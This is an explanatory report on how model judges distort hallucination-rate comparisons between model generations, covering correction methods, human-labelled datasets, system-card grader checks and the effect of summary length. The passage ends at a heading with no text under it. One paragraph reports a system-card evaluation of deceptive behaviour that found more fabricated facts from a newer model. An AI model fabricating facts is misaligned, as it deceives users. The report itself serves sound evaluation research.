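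A very low observed rate limits how high the judge's false-alarm rate can be. The observed rate lies between the false-alarm rate and the sensitivity, so if the judge beats chance, its false-alarm rate can't exceed the observed rate. HHEM flagged about 6 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 831 summaries, so even allowing for sampling noise, its false-alarm rate on those summaries was probably below 2%. On PaLM 2's summaries, where the observed rate was 14.1%, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. False alarms could therefore account for much of the gap between the two models in the table.

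Gemini's 0.7% is much weaker evidence about missed hallucinations. If HHEM raised no false alarms on Gemini's summaries but caught only a fifth of the hallucinations, the true rate would be 3.5%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that catches about that share and that flagged nothing in one test. Corrections rescale the number of flags, so none could recover the true rate from a count of zero.

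### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for *p* gives the standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978):

*p* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Correcting each model's score with the judge's error rates for that model recovers the true hallucination rates in the reversal example: (11.7% − 3%) ÷ 0.87 = 10% and (9.84% − 3%) ÷ 0.57 = 12%.

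In practice the error rates are themselves estimates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the observed rate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the data are compatible with anything from zero to nearly 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 uninfected people. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, point out that the correction also often gives negative rates, which are impossible. Applying a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% to Gemini's 0.7% gives −2.6%, a sign that those error rates don't hold for Gemini's summaries.

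Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt the correction to model judges and give it a confidence interval that includes both sources of noise. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error is

[*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *p*² × Se(1 − Se)/*h* + (1 − *p*)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/*c*] ÷ *J*²,

where *r* is the observed rate on *n* answers, Se and Sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and *h* and *c* are the numbers of hallucinated and consistent answers that people have labelled. For the older model in the example, with 7,500 summaries and 200 labels of each kind, the result is 10% ± 2.6 points. Nearly all the noise comes from the specificity term. Moving labels to where they help most, with 65 hallucinated answers and 335 consistent ones, narrows the margin to 2.2 points. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, intervals of this kind contained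 the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals that took the judge's verdicts at face value almost never did, except at a few true values where the judge's two kinds of error happened to cancel.

An operator who has labelled answers by hand might get a better estimate from those labels alone than from using them to correct the judge's score. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected estimate is more precise than the same number of human labels used directly. For a judge with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it is more precise only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. In Vectara's August 2025 table, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash all had observed rates below 5%.

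Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids this choice by combining both sources. People label a random sample of one model's answers, and the analyst uses the sample to measure how far off the judge is:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate, both on the sample).

If the judge flags 9.8% of the newer model's answers, both overall and in the sample, and people find hallucinations in 12% of the sample, the estimate is 12%. The calculation doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's verdicts by how informative they are. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this weight approaches zero as *J* does, leaving the plain human estimate. Rogan–Gladen instead divides by *J*, even when it is close to zero. Consistent with this, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*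 (2026) finds PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen, especially with weak judges.

Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's error rates to be the same in the labelled set and the test set, but allows the true rates to differ, whereas PPI requires the labelled answers to be representative of the test answers, including in the share that are hallucinated. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) varied the true rate in the labelled set between 30% and 70% and found that Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed under 0.7 points. The paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's continuous scores, was off by as much as 14 points. Rogan–Gladen therefore seems the better choice for reusing old labels on new models, whose true rates have presumably changed, as long as the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

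### Borrowing error rates from older models

Reusing labels from an older model to correct a newer model's score can make the comparison less accurate. Evaluators may do this because annotated answers already exist for 2023 models but not for a model released last week. In the reversal example, applying the older model's error rates to the newer one gives (9.84% − 3%) ÷ 0.87 = 7.9%. The newer model then appears 2.1 points better than the older one, compared with 1.9 points better in the raw scores, when it is actually 2 points worse.

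Li proves the general result. A borrowed correction undoes the shrinkage, but it also divides the distortion from changed error rates by the older model's *J*, so the −3.6 points in the example become −4.1. When two models are close, there is little shrinkage to undo, and the correction mostly amplifies the distortion. The weaker the judge, the greater the amplification.

Li tested how often this matters on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems where automated tests decide whether a fix works. Three judges compared 20 pairs of successive versions of coding agents. Correcting each newer version's score with the older version's error rates raised the average error in the gap from 3.8 points to 19.5 and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. Ordinary noise explains some of this fivefold increase, since in Li's simulations the correction raised the error by about 70% even for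 judges whose error rates did not depend on the version. The three judges were also weak, with typical *J* values of 0.19 to 0.38. For a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, which graded only part of the data, the error rose less, from 3.5 points to 5.2. The error might also rise less for a good hallucination detector, but nobody has run the same test on one.

Fiedler found a case in which a judge ranked two models in the wrong order and a correction with borrowed error rates made the result worse. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large, a judge that read their reasoning, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting the scores with error rates measured on Qwen's answers put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero. PPI++ with labels for both models restored the right order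 but overstated Gemma's lead at about 15 points, so even the better method was inaccurate with a judge this poor.

Switching to PPI doesn't avoid the problem if the labels still come from another model. Fiedler shows that PPI then has to weight the judge's verdicts by 1/*J* to correct for a difference in true rates, which turns it into Rogan–Gladen. Checking that the judge's error rates on the two models don't differ significantly isn't enough either. On mathematics questions, where Gemma and Qwen were practically tied, the difference in Mistral Large's *J* was compatible with zero, but the borrowed correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

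### What it costs to check

Before borrowing error rates, an operator could test whether they have changed. Consider a judge that may catch 90% of hallucinations from one generation and 80% from the other. The usual sample-size formula, for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), gives

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 197

hallucinated answers per generation. At a hallucination rate of 3%, finding that many means reading about 6,600 randomly drawn answers from each generation. At five minutes each, that is 550 hours of work per generation. Vectara's whole collection has little more than 7,700 articles, so the annotators would be reading most of a model's summaries.

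At that point the judge would be unnecessary, because labels for 6,600 random answers already give the true rate to within about 0.4 points. Telling a model with a 3% rate from one with a 5% rate would take labels for only about 1,500 random answers from each, which is fewer than testing the judge's sensitivity requires.

The effect that the sensitivity test measures is also fairly small. At a true rate of 3%, a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80% lowers the observed rate by 0.3 points, while a drop in specificity from 99% to 98% raises it by nearly a full point. Detecting that drop in specificity takes about 2,300 consistent answers per generation, or 2,400 randomly sampled ones. For models with low hallucination rates, auditors should therefore check for false alarms first, unless they have reason to expect a large drop in sensitivity.

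Using the judge alongside human labels has limited benefit. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. In Li's coding comparisons, which used test results on 80 tasks in place of human labels, PPI++ made the confidence interval only about 5% narrower than using the test results alone.

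### Choosing which answers to annotate

Random samples contain so few hallucinations that it makes sense to annotate answers more likely to contain them, such as those the judge flagged. But annotating only flagged answers cannot reveal the hallucinations the judge missed. Walter discusses this problem in medicine, where doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only after a positive test, in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity*. In the reversal example, 77% of the flags on the older model's answers are right, as are 73% of those on the newer model's. Someone who checked only the flags would conclude that the judge is almost equally trustworthy for both models, even though its sensitivity is 90% for one and 60% for the other.

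The solution is to sample some unflagged answers too, with known probabilities, and weight each one by the inverse of its probability. Suppose the newer model has written 10,000 answers. The judge flags 984, of which 720 are hallucinated, and misses 480 hallucinations among the other 9,016. Annotators read all the flagged answers and a random tenth of the rest, about 1,890 answers. They should find around 48 missed hallucinations. Each counts as ten, so the judge's estimated sensitivity is 720 ÷ (720 + 480), or 60%. Without the weights, the estimate would be 720 ÷ 768, or 94%.

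Weighting adds noise because a few heavily weighted answers strongly influence the result. In this example, chance alone could put the estimated sensitivity anywhere from about 54% to 67%. The estimate is precise enough to distinguish the sensitivity from 90%, but not to tell 60% from 65%.

Dobi and colleagues describe a similar design at Pinterest. A separate model's risk scores raise a post's chance of being sampled, but every eligible post keeps some chance of selection. Pinterest never uses the scores as labels, and it estimates its judge's error rates from samples drawn in the same way. Convenience samples, such as answers that were easy to collect or that reviewers found interesting, have no known selection probabilities, so weighting cannot correct them. A set of deliberately difficult articles has a similar flaw because it measures the judge's sensitivity on difficult cases rather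 than on the leaderboard's mixture.

Ameur and colleagues tested randomized audits on four partly simulated agents. Using borrowed error rates led to errors of up to 24.5 points and never gave the correct ranking in 250 runs. Audits with known probabilities kept the average error under 0.3 points for every agent, even though the judge's accuracy varied with the kind of task. Targeting did not always improve precision. When Li oversampled the tasks on which a judge gave the two versions different verdicts, the confidence interval was 15.0 points wide, compared with 14.2 for PPI++ on a random sample of the same size.

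Operators also have to decide in advance when to stop collecting labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions of PPI assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on the results. An operator who checks the interval after every new label and stops once the gap looks decisive breaks that assumption. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of runs. A method designed for repeated checking produced wider intervals, which contained the true value at every check in 99.5% of runs.

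## Whether judges agree with people equally well on older and newer models

Measuring whether a judge's error rates differ between model generations requires human labels on answers from both. Researchers first assembled such labels for systems that are now long obsolete. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) suspected that detectors were improving mainly at catching the mistakes of outdated summarisers. To test this, they merged nine collections of summaries that people had already checked against the source articles into one dataset, AggreFact, and sorted the summaries by the age of the system that wrote them.

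### AggreFact: three ages of summariser

The oldest summaries came from systems that predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The middle group came from early transformers such as GPT-2, and the newest from T5, BART and PEGASUS, the leading summarisers of about 2020. Tang and colleagues ran nine detectors on the summaries, of which five were built for the task and four were ChatGPT prompts. The table shows balanced accuracy on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles for five of the detectors, and the average for all nine.

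| Detector | Pre-transformer | Early transformer | T5, BART, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |
| ChatGPT, yes/no verdict | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| ChatGPT, score from 0 to 100 | 71.0% | 63.6% | 48.0% |
| Average of all nine | 72.6% | 66.9% | 59.8% |

All nine judges scored 1.5 to 23 points lower on the newest summaries than on the oldest. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the older systems' obvious errors, such as repetition, which are easier to detect than the subtler errors of later systems.

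Overall accuracy obscured the drop because about 70% of the test summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles came from the oldest group of systems, which nobody used any more. QAFactEval was the best of the nine detectors on the oldest summaries but fifth best on the newest.

The drop did not appear on XSum, a collection of news articles with short, loosely worded summaries. The eight detectors with results for every age group averaged 58.3% on the oldest summaries, 62.8% on the middle group and 60.1% on the newest. QAFactEval also did better on the newest XSum summaries than on the oldest. So newer summaries are not always harder to grade, and the effect of a model's age can depend on the kind of summary it writes.

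AggreFact also gives detectors an easier test than a leaderboard does. Tang and colleagues tuned a separate cutoff for each score-based detector on each dataset and model age group before measuring its accuracy. If a detector scored all newer models' summaries slightly higher, this tuning would have cancelled the shift. Vectara's leaderboard uses a single cutoff, which would not correct for it.

The individual figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. In a second analysis of the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries, which used a single cutoff per detector, SummaC-Conv's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 61.0% and QuestEval's rose from 63.7% to 70.2%. The human labels were also inconsistent. Tang and colleagues found 100 summaries with opposite labels in different datasets, and settled those cases themselves. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged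 from 0.34 to 0.81 across the datasets that reported it. Random labeling errors pull any detector's measured accuracy towards 50%, so if the newest summaries had the noisiest labels, those errors would explain part of the drop.

### Four collections of human labels

The oldest summaries in Tamber and colleagues' 2025 comparison come from AggreFact's newest group. The other three collections contain summaries by chat models. The table gives balanced accuracy on whole summaries. GPT-4o used the prompt from the FACTS Grounding leaderboard.

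| Collection | Writers include | HHEM-2.1-Open | Bespoke-MiniCheck | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, newest group | T5, BART, PEGASUS | 76.6% | 79.9% | 81.6% |
| RAGTruth | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 | 64.4% | 79.4% | 82.6% |
| TofuEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo, Vicuna, WizardLM | 69.4% | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| FaithBench | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 | 52.6% | 55.7% | 65.9% |

For *RAGTruth* (2024), annotators with degrees in English, communications or related fields marked the exact words that the source did not support. For *TofuEval* (2024), a paid team in the United States labeled dialogue summaries that each focused on a chosen topic. The table includes only the meeting summaries.

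Judges' agreement with people on AggreFact and RAGTruth seems to depend more on the size of the judge than on the age of the text. From AggreFact to RAGTruth, HHEM lost 12 points, although Vectara had trained it on RAGTruth's training set. Four other small detectors lost between 8 and 26 points. Bespoke-MiniCheck, with 7 billion parameters, lost almost nothing, and GPT-4o gained a point. A leaderboard that relied on a small detector would have had a comparability problem when chat models replaced fine-tuned summarisers. Using a large judge might have avoided it.

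Every judge does much worse on FaithBench, but its articles were chosen for difficulty. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, ran five judges, including HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o, on summaries from Vectara's leaderboard, and kept articles on which the judges had disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. If a judge has the same error rates on two models, the gap it shows between them is the true gap multiplied by (twice its balanced accuracy minus 1). HHEM would therefore show a 10-point gap as 5.3 points on AggreFact and as half a point on FaithBench.

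Selecting summaries on which the judges disagree lowers their accuracy. When five yes/no verdicts on a summary differ, at least one is wrong, so the judges' average accuracy on such summaries can't exceed 80%, however accurate they are on others. If the verdicts split three to two, the limit is 60%.

HHEM's results on separate claims suggest that the way FaithBench's cases were selected accounts for much of its drop in accuracy. Bao and colleagues selected the cases using verdicts on whole summaries. When Tamber and colleagues split the summaries into claims and had HHEM grade each one, its accuracy on FaithBench rose from 52.6% to 66.7%, and the gap between its accuracy on AggreFact and on FaithBench shrank from 24 points to 6.5. But Bespoke-MiniCheck's accuracy also fell sharply, even though it wasn't used in the selection, so the chosen cases are hard for other judges too. FaithBench combines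 newer writing with deliberately difficult cases, and these figures don't show how much each contributes to the drop.

The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. A different prompt raised GPT-4o's TofuEval score from 76.3% to 81.6%, a change as large as the gap between its TofuEval and AggreFact scores in the table.

A cleaner comparison would keep the documents fixed and vary only the model. RAGTruth allows this in principle, because six models answered the same questions. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives hallucination rates for RAGTruth's 5,767 question-answering responses, from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2 model. If each of the six models wrote a sixth of the responses, GPT-4 produced about 42 hallucinated answers and the small Llama model about 490. If a judge's sensitivity were measured at 80% on those 42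 answers, the margin of error would be 12 points either way. RAGTruth therefore has the least evidence about missed errors for GPT-4, the best model in the set, and would have even less for a model that hallucinates less than GPT-4.

RAGTruth's annotator agreement has a similar weakness. Two people labelled every response, and they agreed on whether it contained a hallucination 91.8% of the time. That is good for the collection as a whole, but for GPT-4's answers alone it would be barely better than chance, because two annotators who each flagged a random 4.4% of them would agree 91.6% of the time. RAGTruth's annotators agreed on which words were hallucinated 78.8% of the time.

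### What FaithBench's annotators disagreed about

In a study by Bao and colleagues, 11 annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect passages in summaries and gave each passage one of three labels. *Unwanted* passages contradict the article or add something that is neither in the article nor true. *Benign* passages add something that is absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic. *Questionable* passages are ones reasonable readers might disagree about. Each summary took the label of its worst passage, or counted as consistent if no passage was marked.

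Two or three people read each summary, using software that highlighted the article sentences closest in meaning to any passage they selected. They worked alone at first, then met to discuss their disagreements. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement. In the first round, alpha was as low as 0. After discussion, it reached 0.748 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones, and 0.58 when questionable summaries had their own category and benign ones counted as consistent.

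The annotators had talked to each other before they produced the higher figures, so those figures can't show how well a new pair would agree. The first round is a better guide, and agreement there was sometimes poor even though the annotators were experts, had practised on 30 summaries, and were reading articles of only a few hundred words. Vectara's current collection includes articles of up to 32,000 tokens.

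How researchers treat borderline cases also affects a judge's score. Bao and colleagues counted questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as consistent, and GPT-4o scored 56.3%. Tamber and colleagues excluded both categories and labeled each remaining summary by the annotators' majority vote instead of the most severe label. GPT-4o then scored 62.5% with nearly the same prompt. HHEM's score hardly changed, at 51.4% in the first study and 52.6% in the second.

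### FaithJudge: learning from annotated summaries

In FaithBench, ten models summarised every article. Tamber and colleagues' hybrid judge, FaithJudge, is given nine of an article's annotated summaries before it grades the tenth. The annotations show where models tend to go wrong on that article and how strict the annotators were.

With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of 396 unwanted summaries and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones:

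sensitivity = 322 ÷ 396 = 81.3%

specificity = 176 ÷ 203 = 86.7%

These two rates average 84.0%, the balanced accuracy that Tamber and colleagues report, and a judge with these rates would measure a true 10-point gap as 6.8 points. These figures exclude the summaries labeled questionable or benign, which make up a fifth of the collection. FaithJudge flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones. In a slightly different test that counted both kinds as hallucinated, its balanced accuracy was 77.6%.

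Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten models by their number of hallucinated summaries and counted the pairs that each judge put in the opposite order from the annotators. Of the 45 pairs, FaithJudge reversed 6 and Vectara's HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. Random ordering would reverse about 22.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM because its ranking comes from the whole leaderboard, while the annotators and FaithJudge graded only the difficult articles. The figure of 16 may not be stable either. Bao and colleagues also print the leaderboard's order for the same ten models, and it differs from their annotators' order on only 6 pairs, ignoring ties and counting all three kinds of hallucination. Vectara kept updating the leaderboard, and the two papers combine the annotators' labels differently, which may explain the discrepancy. FaithJudge's clearly higher balanced accuracy is better evidence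 that it is the better judge.

It is harder to say whether FaithJudge treats all ten models alike. Tamber and colleagues noticed that it flagged fewer summaries by Command-R, Mistral and Qwen than annotators had marked as unwanted. It could be biased in favour of those three models, but a judge with identical error rates for every model would produce the same pattern, because these three had the most unwanted summaries. If FaithJudge's overall rates applied to the mix of labels that Bao and colleagues found for each model, it would flag about 70% of Command-R's summaries, where annotators marked 74% as unwanted, and 49% of GPT-4o's, where annotators marked 39%. Settling the question would require estimating FaithJudge's sensitivity separately for each model, and with about 40 unwanted summaries per model, each estimate would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points.

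FaithJudge's 84% also comes from a favourable situation, in which models of the same period wrote both the annotated examples and the summary under test. Its leaderboard uses those same examples, along with RAGTruth examples from GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, to grade newer models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tamber and colleagues found that sensitivity rises with the number of annotated examples in the prompt, so the examples clearly help the judge find errors. The examples will probably help less if a newer model makes kinds of mistakes that none of the older ones made. Testing this would take fairly little work. Annotators could label a recent model's summaries of the same 75 articles, and the judge could grade them using only the old examples.

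### Labels on reasoning and frontier models

Human-labelled answers come from older models than the ones leaderboards rank. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, reviewed 23 collections and then built their own, TRIVIA+. It has documents of up to 94,000 characters and as many as six annotations per answer, but its answers come from only three models: Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a commercial model released in 2024 that the researchers could not name for legal reasons.

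TRIVIA+ is also unsuitable for comparing those models because of how Chen and colleagues chose its questions. To find more hallucinations for the same annotation effort, they kept questions on which the commercial model's answer shared few words with the correct one, then put the same questions to the other two models. The set therefore over-represents questions the commercial model probably failed, which would make that model's hallucination rate look too high compared with the other two.

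Chen and colleagues provide good evidence that hallucinations a model writes on request are a poor substitute for natural ones when testing a judge. A detector they trained reached an F1 score of 99.6% on invented hallucinations but only 66% to 69% on naturally occurring ones. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right.

Some of the human labels for reasoning models measure faithfulness rather than factual accuracy. Annotators for *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) read models' written reasoning and decided whether it reflected how the model had reached its answer. Reasoning with factual errors could still count as faithful, so these labels can't be used to check a hallucination judge.

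*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist, asked 33 models for his biography and marked the false statements himself. The models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and include reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. He then gave five judges a list of every false statement he had found and asked them which ones appeared in each biography.

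| Judge | Share of flags that were right | Share of errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

The spread is striking because the judges had an easier task than on a leaderboard. They already had the list of errors and only had to match it to the text. Replacing one judge with another would clearly change the scores. But the results provide little evidence about differences between generations, because the biographies contained only about 100 false statements in total, more than half of them from seven models. Thirteen models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, made no false statements, so their biographies could show whether judges raised false alarms but not whether they missed errors. The test also measured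 whether statements about one person were true, not whether a source text supported them.

Judges have improved since the comparison by Tamber and colleagues, in which large prompted models generally did best. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *FaithLens* that their trained 8-billion-parameter detector outperformed GPT-5.2 and o3 on a set of 12 tasks, so a small detector may no longer be the weaker choice. But a better overall result doesn't mean that a detector agrees with people equally well on older and newer models, as AggreFact showed for earlier detectors.

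### Checks that AI companies publish

AI companies can have people check their newest models' answers before anyone else can. They report some of these checks in system cards, the documents on testing and safety that accompany a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a check of a factuality grader, a model with web access that picks out the factual claims in ChatGPT's answers and looks for errors. People independently assessed the claims the grader had picked out and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI staff reviewed the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people had.

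OpenAI then used the grader to compare model generations. According to its chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 12.7% of claims by the reasoning model o3 were incorrect, compared with 4.5% for its successor, the reasoning version of GPT-5. The rates were 12.9% for GPT-4o and 9.6% for its successor, the faster version of GPT-5.

The 75% figure doesn't show whether the grader was equally accurate on the old and new models, but we can calculate how much its accuracy would have to differ to explain each gap. Ignoring false alarms, the grader could account for the whole improvement over o3 only if its detection rate for GPT-5's errors were about a third of its rate for o3's. That seems unlikely. The improvement over GPT-4o is less certain, because a grader that caught 90% of GPT-4o's errors and 67% of its successor's would produce the same gap even if the two models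 were equally accurate. In some cases, AggreFact's detectors lost a comparable amount of balanced accuracy.

It is also unclear which claims the 75% agreement rate covers. The grader marked no more than 12.9% of any of these models' claims as incorrect. If people had checked a random sample of the same traffic and disagreed with the grader on 25% of it, at least 12% of all claims would be ones that the grader accepted and people rejected. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that the grader caught more errors than people did. Perhaps the sample contained extra claims that the grader had flagged, or perhaps people and the grader chose among more than two verdicts. In either case, 75% is not the grader's accuracy on ordinary traffic. People also checked only the claims that the grader had extracted, so they could not find errors in claims it had skipped.

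Later cards provide less evidence. For GPT-5.5, released in 2026, OpenAI tested conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, but gave no figure for human agreement in that part of the card. The same card describes a suspected failure of invariance in an evaluation of deceptive behaviour, which found more fabricated facts from GPT-5.5 than from GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that its method of removing personal details from conversations caused false alarms, possibly at different rates for the two models, but had not yet established whether the increase was real.

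An agreement figure also goes out of date when a company changes its grader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers generally not to compare its safety scores directly with those in earlier cards, because graders and datasets change. The 75% figure from August 2025 therefore doesn't show how well OpenAI's current grader agrees with people. It doesn't apply to other companies' tests either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 uses factual questions that the model answers without looking anything up. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Checking a grader on that test would require separate human labels, including labels for what counts as abstaining.

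### When the judge is right and the annotator is wrong

If OpenAI's staff read the disagreements correctly, some of the 25% comes from human mistakes, but we can't tell how much from the agreement rate alone. Agreement would be 75% if the grader were perfect and people were right about 75% of the claims, or if people were perfect and the grader were right 75% of the time. It would also be about 75% (0.85² + 0.15²) if each were right about 85% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated.

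Human mistakes matter most for comparing generations if people miss more of the newer models' errors. Suppose an older and a newer model each write 1,000 answers, 100 of them hallucinated, and a perfect judge flags exactly those. Annotators find 90 of the older model's hallucinations but only 60 of the newer model's, because the newer model's are subtler.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
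| True hallucinations | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged by the perfect judge | 100 | 100 |
| Found by annotators | 90 | 60 |
| Judge's apparent false alarms | 10 of 910 (1.1%) | 40 of 940 (4.3%) |
| Rate after "correcting" the judge | 9% | 6% |

An auditor who trusted these labels would wrongly conclude that the perfect judge was biased against the newer model. Using the apparent error rates to correct the judge's already accurate scores would then make the newer model look a third better than the older one, when the two are equally bad.

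The opposite case is harder to notice. If the judge and the annotators miss the same 40 subtle hallucinations, they agree on every answer, and the judge's apparent sensitivity is 100% instead of 60%. This could easily happen when both rely on the same cues, such as a wrong name or date, and overlook a summary that subtly changes what caused what.

Annotators seem to have made mistakes in several of these studies. Tamber and colleagues found some wrong labels in FaithBench, so some of FaithJudge's 74 misses and 27 false alarms may be the annotators' mistakes. FaithJudge also receives those annotators' other labels before it gives a verdict, and may agree with them partly because its verdicts reproduce their habits. Monperrus's list of errors was incomplete for at least one model, for which he recorded "≥ 10" false statements. A judge that found an unlisted error in that model's output would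 have lost marks for it.

Reviewing the disagreements a second time, as OpenAI did, is sensible, but it misses every case in which the judge and the annotator made the same mistake. The reviewers should also read a random sample of the cases on which both agreed, without knowing which verdict came from the judge or which model wrote the answer. They could then estimate the error rates of the judge and the annotators separately for each model generation. The sample of agreements would have to be large, since shared mistakes are probably rare. If the judge and the annotators had both overlooked a hallucination in 2% of the answers they passed, reviewers would need to read about 50 of those answers to find each one.

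## How response length and refusals change what is counted

Even a judge that made no mistakes could produce hallucination rates that aren't comparable between model generations. The rate depends on what a leaderboard counts as one answer and which answers it excludes, and newer models may write longer answers or refuse to answer more often than older ones. Either difference can change the rate even if the model's chance of getting any particular fact wrong stays the same.

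### Longer answers have more chances to fail

Vectara's leaderboard fails a whole summary for a single unsupported claim. Suppose each of a summary's *n* claims has the same chance *q* of being unsupported, and errors occur independently. All *n* claims are then supported with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so a perfect judge would flag this share of summaries:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being unsupported (*q* = 1%), at least one unsupported claim will appear in 4.9% of summaries with 5 claims, 14.0% with 15 and 39.5% with 50. A model that went from 5 claims per summary to 15 would look almost three times as prone to hallucination, although 99% of its claims would still be supported.

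Real errors probably cluster within summaries. A model that confuses the plaintiff with the defendant may repeat the mistake in several sentences, but the summary still counts as one failure. The failure rate would then grow more slowly with length than the formula predicts.

Vectara publishes each model's average summary length next to its hallucination rate, so readers can estimate how much of a gap length could explain. In the August 2025 standings, PaLM 2 averaged 87 words per summary and had a hallucination rate of 14.1%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 65 words and had a rate of 0.7%. If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, cutting PaLM 2's summaries to 65 words would lower its rate to 1 − 0.859^(65/87), or 10.7%. Length would then account for only about 3.4 of the 13.4 points between them. PaLM 2's summaries would have to be more than 20 times as long as Gemini's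 to explain the whole gap.

Length matters more when hallucination rates are close. If two models have the same chance of error per word, and one has a rate of 2.0% with 65-word responses, the other will have a rate of 2.7% with 87-word responses. In the same standings, the rates for GPT-5 at its high setting, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo all differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

Average length is only a rough guide to the failure rate, because under the formula the rate doesn't rise linearly with the number of claims. A model whose summaries all contain 50 claims would fail 39.5% of the time. If half its summaries had 5 claims and half had 95, the average would still be 50, but the model would fail 33.2% of the time.

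Vectara's prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, which prevents large differences in summary length for short articles but not for long ones. For a 5,000-word article, one model might write 100 words and another the full 1,000. If summaries make one claim every ten words and each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, the shorter summary has about a 10% chance of containing an error and the longer one 63%. Vectara's published procedure also doesn't mention a penalty for exceeding the limit.

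Vectara found that hallucination rates rise with article length, as it had expected. Long articles are presumably harder to summarise faithfully, but they also allow longer summaries, so part of the trend may come from the counting rule. Separating these two effects would require comparing equally long summaries of short and long articles.

When Vectara launched its current leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a hallucination rate of 3.3% and the newer Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%. Length alone could explain that gap only if Gemini 3 Pro's summaries contained more than four times as many claims. The 20% limit allows this on long articles, but both models were asked for a concise summary in the same way, so length probably explains at most part of the gap.

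Counting whole answers still makes sense for some purposes. Someone who forwards a summary without checking it needs to know whether it contains any error, and a longer summary is more likely to contain one. Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule in Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, where one material hallucination reduces the score for a task to zero even if the work meets every other requirement. If a legal document makes 200 claims and each has a 0.1% chance of being a material hallucination, 18% of such documents would score zero. For HealthBench, which tests replies to health questions, the company instead reports a score adjusted for length.

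### Counting claims instead of answers

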